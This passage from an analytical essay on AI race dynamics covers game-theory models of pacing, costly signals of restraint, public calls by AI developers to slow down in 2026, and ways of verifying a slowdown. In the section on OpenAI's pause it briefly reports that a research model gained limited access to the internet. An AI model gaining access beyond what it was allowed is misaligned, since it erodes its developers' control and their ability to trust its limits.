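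If one company starts ahead, the pacing equilibrium differs sharply from a contest between assessors because the stronger side gives way. The leader slows down or stops while the follower races to catch up, and then they advance together. The leader waits because it expects its rival to show restraint once they are level. It will wait only if the technology isn't too far ahead of safety research. Otherwise the wait is so long and dangerous that the leader prefers to keep its advantage.

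A follower that catches up with the leader may not slow down if it fears disaster less than the leader does or sees a better chance of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this problem with two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing side wins, or pause to make it safe. They call the case where the leader pauses and the follower races "Subversion".

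Suppose the follower has a 10% chance of winning if both states make the same choice and a 40% chance if only the leader pauses. A safe victory is worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance of occurring if the winner raced, costs each state 3. If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.1 by pausing too and 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.16 by racing, so it races. The leader still does better by pausing (0.42) than by racing (0.32), because racing too would make a catastrophe more likely. If a catastrophe cost each state 5, the follower would get only 0.04 by racing, so it would pause as well.

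The leader's restraint can therefore encourage a follower that doesn't take the danger seriously enough. When the two states are nearly equal, Roussel and colleagues find that a race is the most likely outcome unless both believe a catastrophe would be very damaging. They also find a "Trust" case, in which both states want a mutual pause but each fears the other will exploit the pause. Evidence of restraint would be most useful to states in that position.

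### Progress that rivals can't see

AI developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag. A company that breaks an agreement to pace itself can then race unobserved until its new models come out. By the time its rival reacts, the company has a lead the rival can't close.

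With the values in the last table and a hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum lag of about seven months. If models stay hidden for longer than that, each company gains by cheating and the agreement fails. With a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only about a month. With a hazard of 1 or more, the danger alone sustains pacing, however long the lag.

From outside, a developer that is holding back looks much like one that hasn't yet released its new model. A rival might have read Google's long gap between full-sized models in 2026 as restraint, until the next one turned out to be far stronger.

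Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company and track what it is developing. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could do this work.

This advice partly conflicts with the earlier models. In the patent races, a company that reveals a breakthrough may make a close rival work harder, and in *Racing to Ruin* faster news can undermine an agreement between companies that distrust each other. An evaluator could avoid part of the problem by reporting only whether a company had kept to the agreed pace. Rivals would then learn whether the company was holding back, but not what its unreleased models could do. The reports would also have to come quickly.

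Developers test and use AI systems before releasing them, and those systems can do damage before any rival knows they exist. The lag model leaves out this danger of secrecy, because in it a hidden system can't cause a disaster until its release. Outside access to internal work is therefore more valuable than it is in the lag model.

### Promises that a cheat would also make

A company can announce that it is slowing down and then carry on. *Demonstrating Restraint* deals with a related problem between states, in which the United States has to convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It adapts a theory about the opposite problem, how a state shows resolve. For example, a state that mobilises its troops in a crisis makes a sacrifice that a state unwilling to fight might refuse to make.

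Spending money in advance works less well for showing restraint than for showing strength, because the state that plans to break its promise has the most to gain from being believed. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a state that will keep its word and 100 to one that will exploit the trust. The honest state would spend up to 10 to prove its intentions, but the dishonest one would be willing to spend the same. This is the opposite of a handicap, because the spending is easier for the liar to justify.

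A deposit works better. Suppose a state hands over 95 and gets it back only if it keeps its promise. The state would gain 10 by keeping its promise but only 5 by breaking it, since it would gain 100 and lose the 95, so it does better to keep its word.

*Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
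| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | A damaged reputation may matter little to a state with overwhelming power |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models follow published rules | A dishonest state would pay too |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | A dishonest state would pay too |
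| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating |

Two further problems affect all four. Powerful AI could make its owner so rich that a deposit which looks enormous today would later seem trivial. Intentions can also change, because new people take over or because power changes the people who have it. In a company, the next chief executive may not feel bound by the last one's promises.

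The most practical deposit may be computer chips. A state could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the state broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the question of when to return the deposit, because the state can use the chips while they remain abroad. But a sufficiently powerful state might take them back by force.

An AI developer couldn't do that so easily. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from its competitors. If a rental contract let the owner of the computers cut off a customer that broke a promise to slow down, it would work rather like a deposit. But the owner would have to be neutral, since a rival would have a reason to find a violation.

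A signal of restraint can work without removing all doubt. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that rivals may be unsure whether an overwhelming advantage is possible, so partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from extreme measures. *Racing to Ruin* supports this with its example of a two-year delay. If one company raised its rival's belief in its willingness to stop from 10% to 20%, endless racing would no longer be certain to remain stable.

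### The calls to slow down in 2026

Developers began making public statements of restraint in summer 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind.

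The statement asked only for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and its signatories disagreed among themselves, The Decoder notes. The statement also described the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the companies' view that no lab could risk braking alone.

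In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. If the AI race is like this, knowing that a rival had stopped would only encourage a developer to go faster. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements in January fit a different game, in which each would stop if the others did. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, the race is this second kind of game when the hazard is between the two cutoffs.

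Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that a few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Hassabis soon did too.

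Some critics objected to the premise. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. Others, including the economist Tyler Cowen, have argued that if one side slows down, a rival will press ahead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had earlier made this argument about an American moratorium on superintelligence. It pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced plans to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

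The writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. A leader has a selfish reason to want everyone to stop where they are, because that would preserve its lead. Support for a slowdown is therefore more convincing from a company that would give something up, such as a follower that expects to overtake or a leader that offers to wait.

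The statements were weak signals. Because they were public, a chief executive who ignored them might lose some credibility, but they set no speed limit that anyone could break. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) said it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, found the agreement remarkable but thought other forces were still pushing for speed.

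Google, Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new leading models at short intervals that autumn, so the release dates gave rivals little evidence of restraint. The statements may still have been sincere, since companies had trained some of those models earlier and were asking for a joint slowdown that nobody had yet organised.

### OpenAI's pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November.

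OpenAI used the September pause to deal with a safety failure of its own. The pause shows that a leading developer can interrupt its most important work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. No other developer seems to have announced a matching pause, and in Fudenberg and Koh's terms there was no agreement for one to join.

Even a rival that wanted to respond could hardly have checked what OpenAI was doing. A pause in training affects releases only months later, when ordinary delays may hide it. At Google's release rate that autumn, about 40% of 11-day periods would have had no release by chance.

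It is also hard to say how much OpenAI gave up. Its planned spending on computing for 2026 comes to about $1.5 billion over 11 days, but the pause covered only some of its work, and OpenAI could use the idle chips for other things. A developer that planned to race could absorb the loss from a pause like this, so the pause is better evidence that OpenAI can stop than that it would stay stopped if a rival kept going.

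### Checking that development has slowed

Verifying a slowdown would require establishing that a developer's declared models are within the agreed limits and that it has no undeclared ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes both as difficult, partly because the methods are new and partly because developers want to protect their secrets. Protected chips and cryptographic proofs can't rule out undeclared models.

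The main proposal for finding hidden models is to track computing power, because developers need huge numbers of chips to train a leading model. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres and look for any that were missing from the records. They would have to be very thorough, because even if they accounted for 95% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, the remaining 5% would be $2.5 billion, five times what the company spent on final training runs in 2024.

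Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. Final training runs take up a small share of developers' research computing, so a limit on those runs alone would barely restrict the experiments that lead to better methods. A company can also improve its models by finding ways to train them with less computing, which a chip count wouldn't reveal.

Research is also getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem were running a model, much as a customer's agents would, but they were doing research. If developers use thousands of agents to improve their next model, inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on as well as how much computing they used.

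Another proposal is to build the limits into the chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms on the hardware that could prevent certain uses. These might take several years to develop, and they wouldn't cover chips already installed.

Embedded evaluators could start sooner, because they need access more than new technology. They could read training logs, compare them with computing bills and talk to staff. But a company could still hide a project from them, and evaluators who depend on the company for access might be reluctant to accuse it.

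How often evaluators would need to check depends on the danger. If they visited every three months, a developer that started racing just after one visit could hide it until the next. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, quarterly visits would be enough to sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.9, but at 0.6 the visits would have to be monthly.
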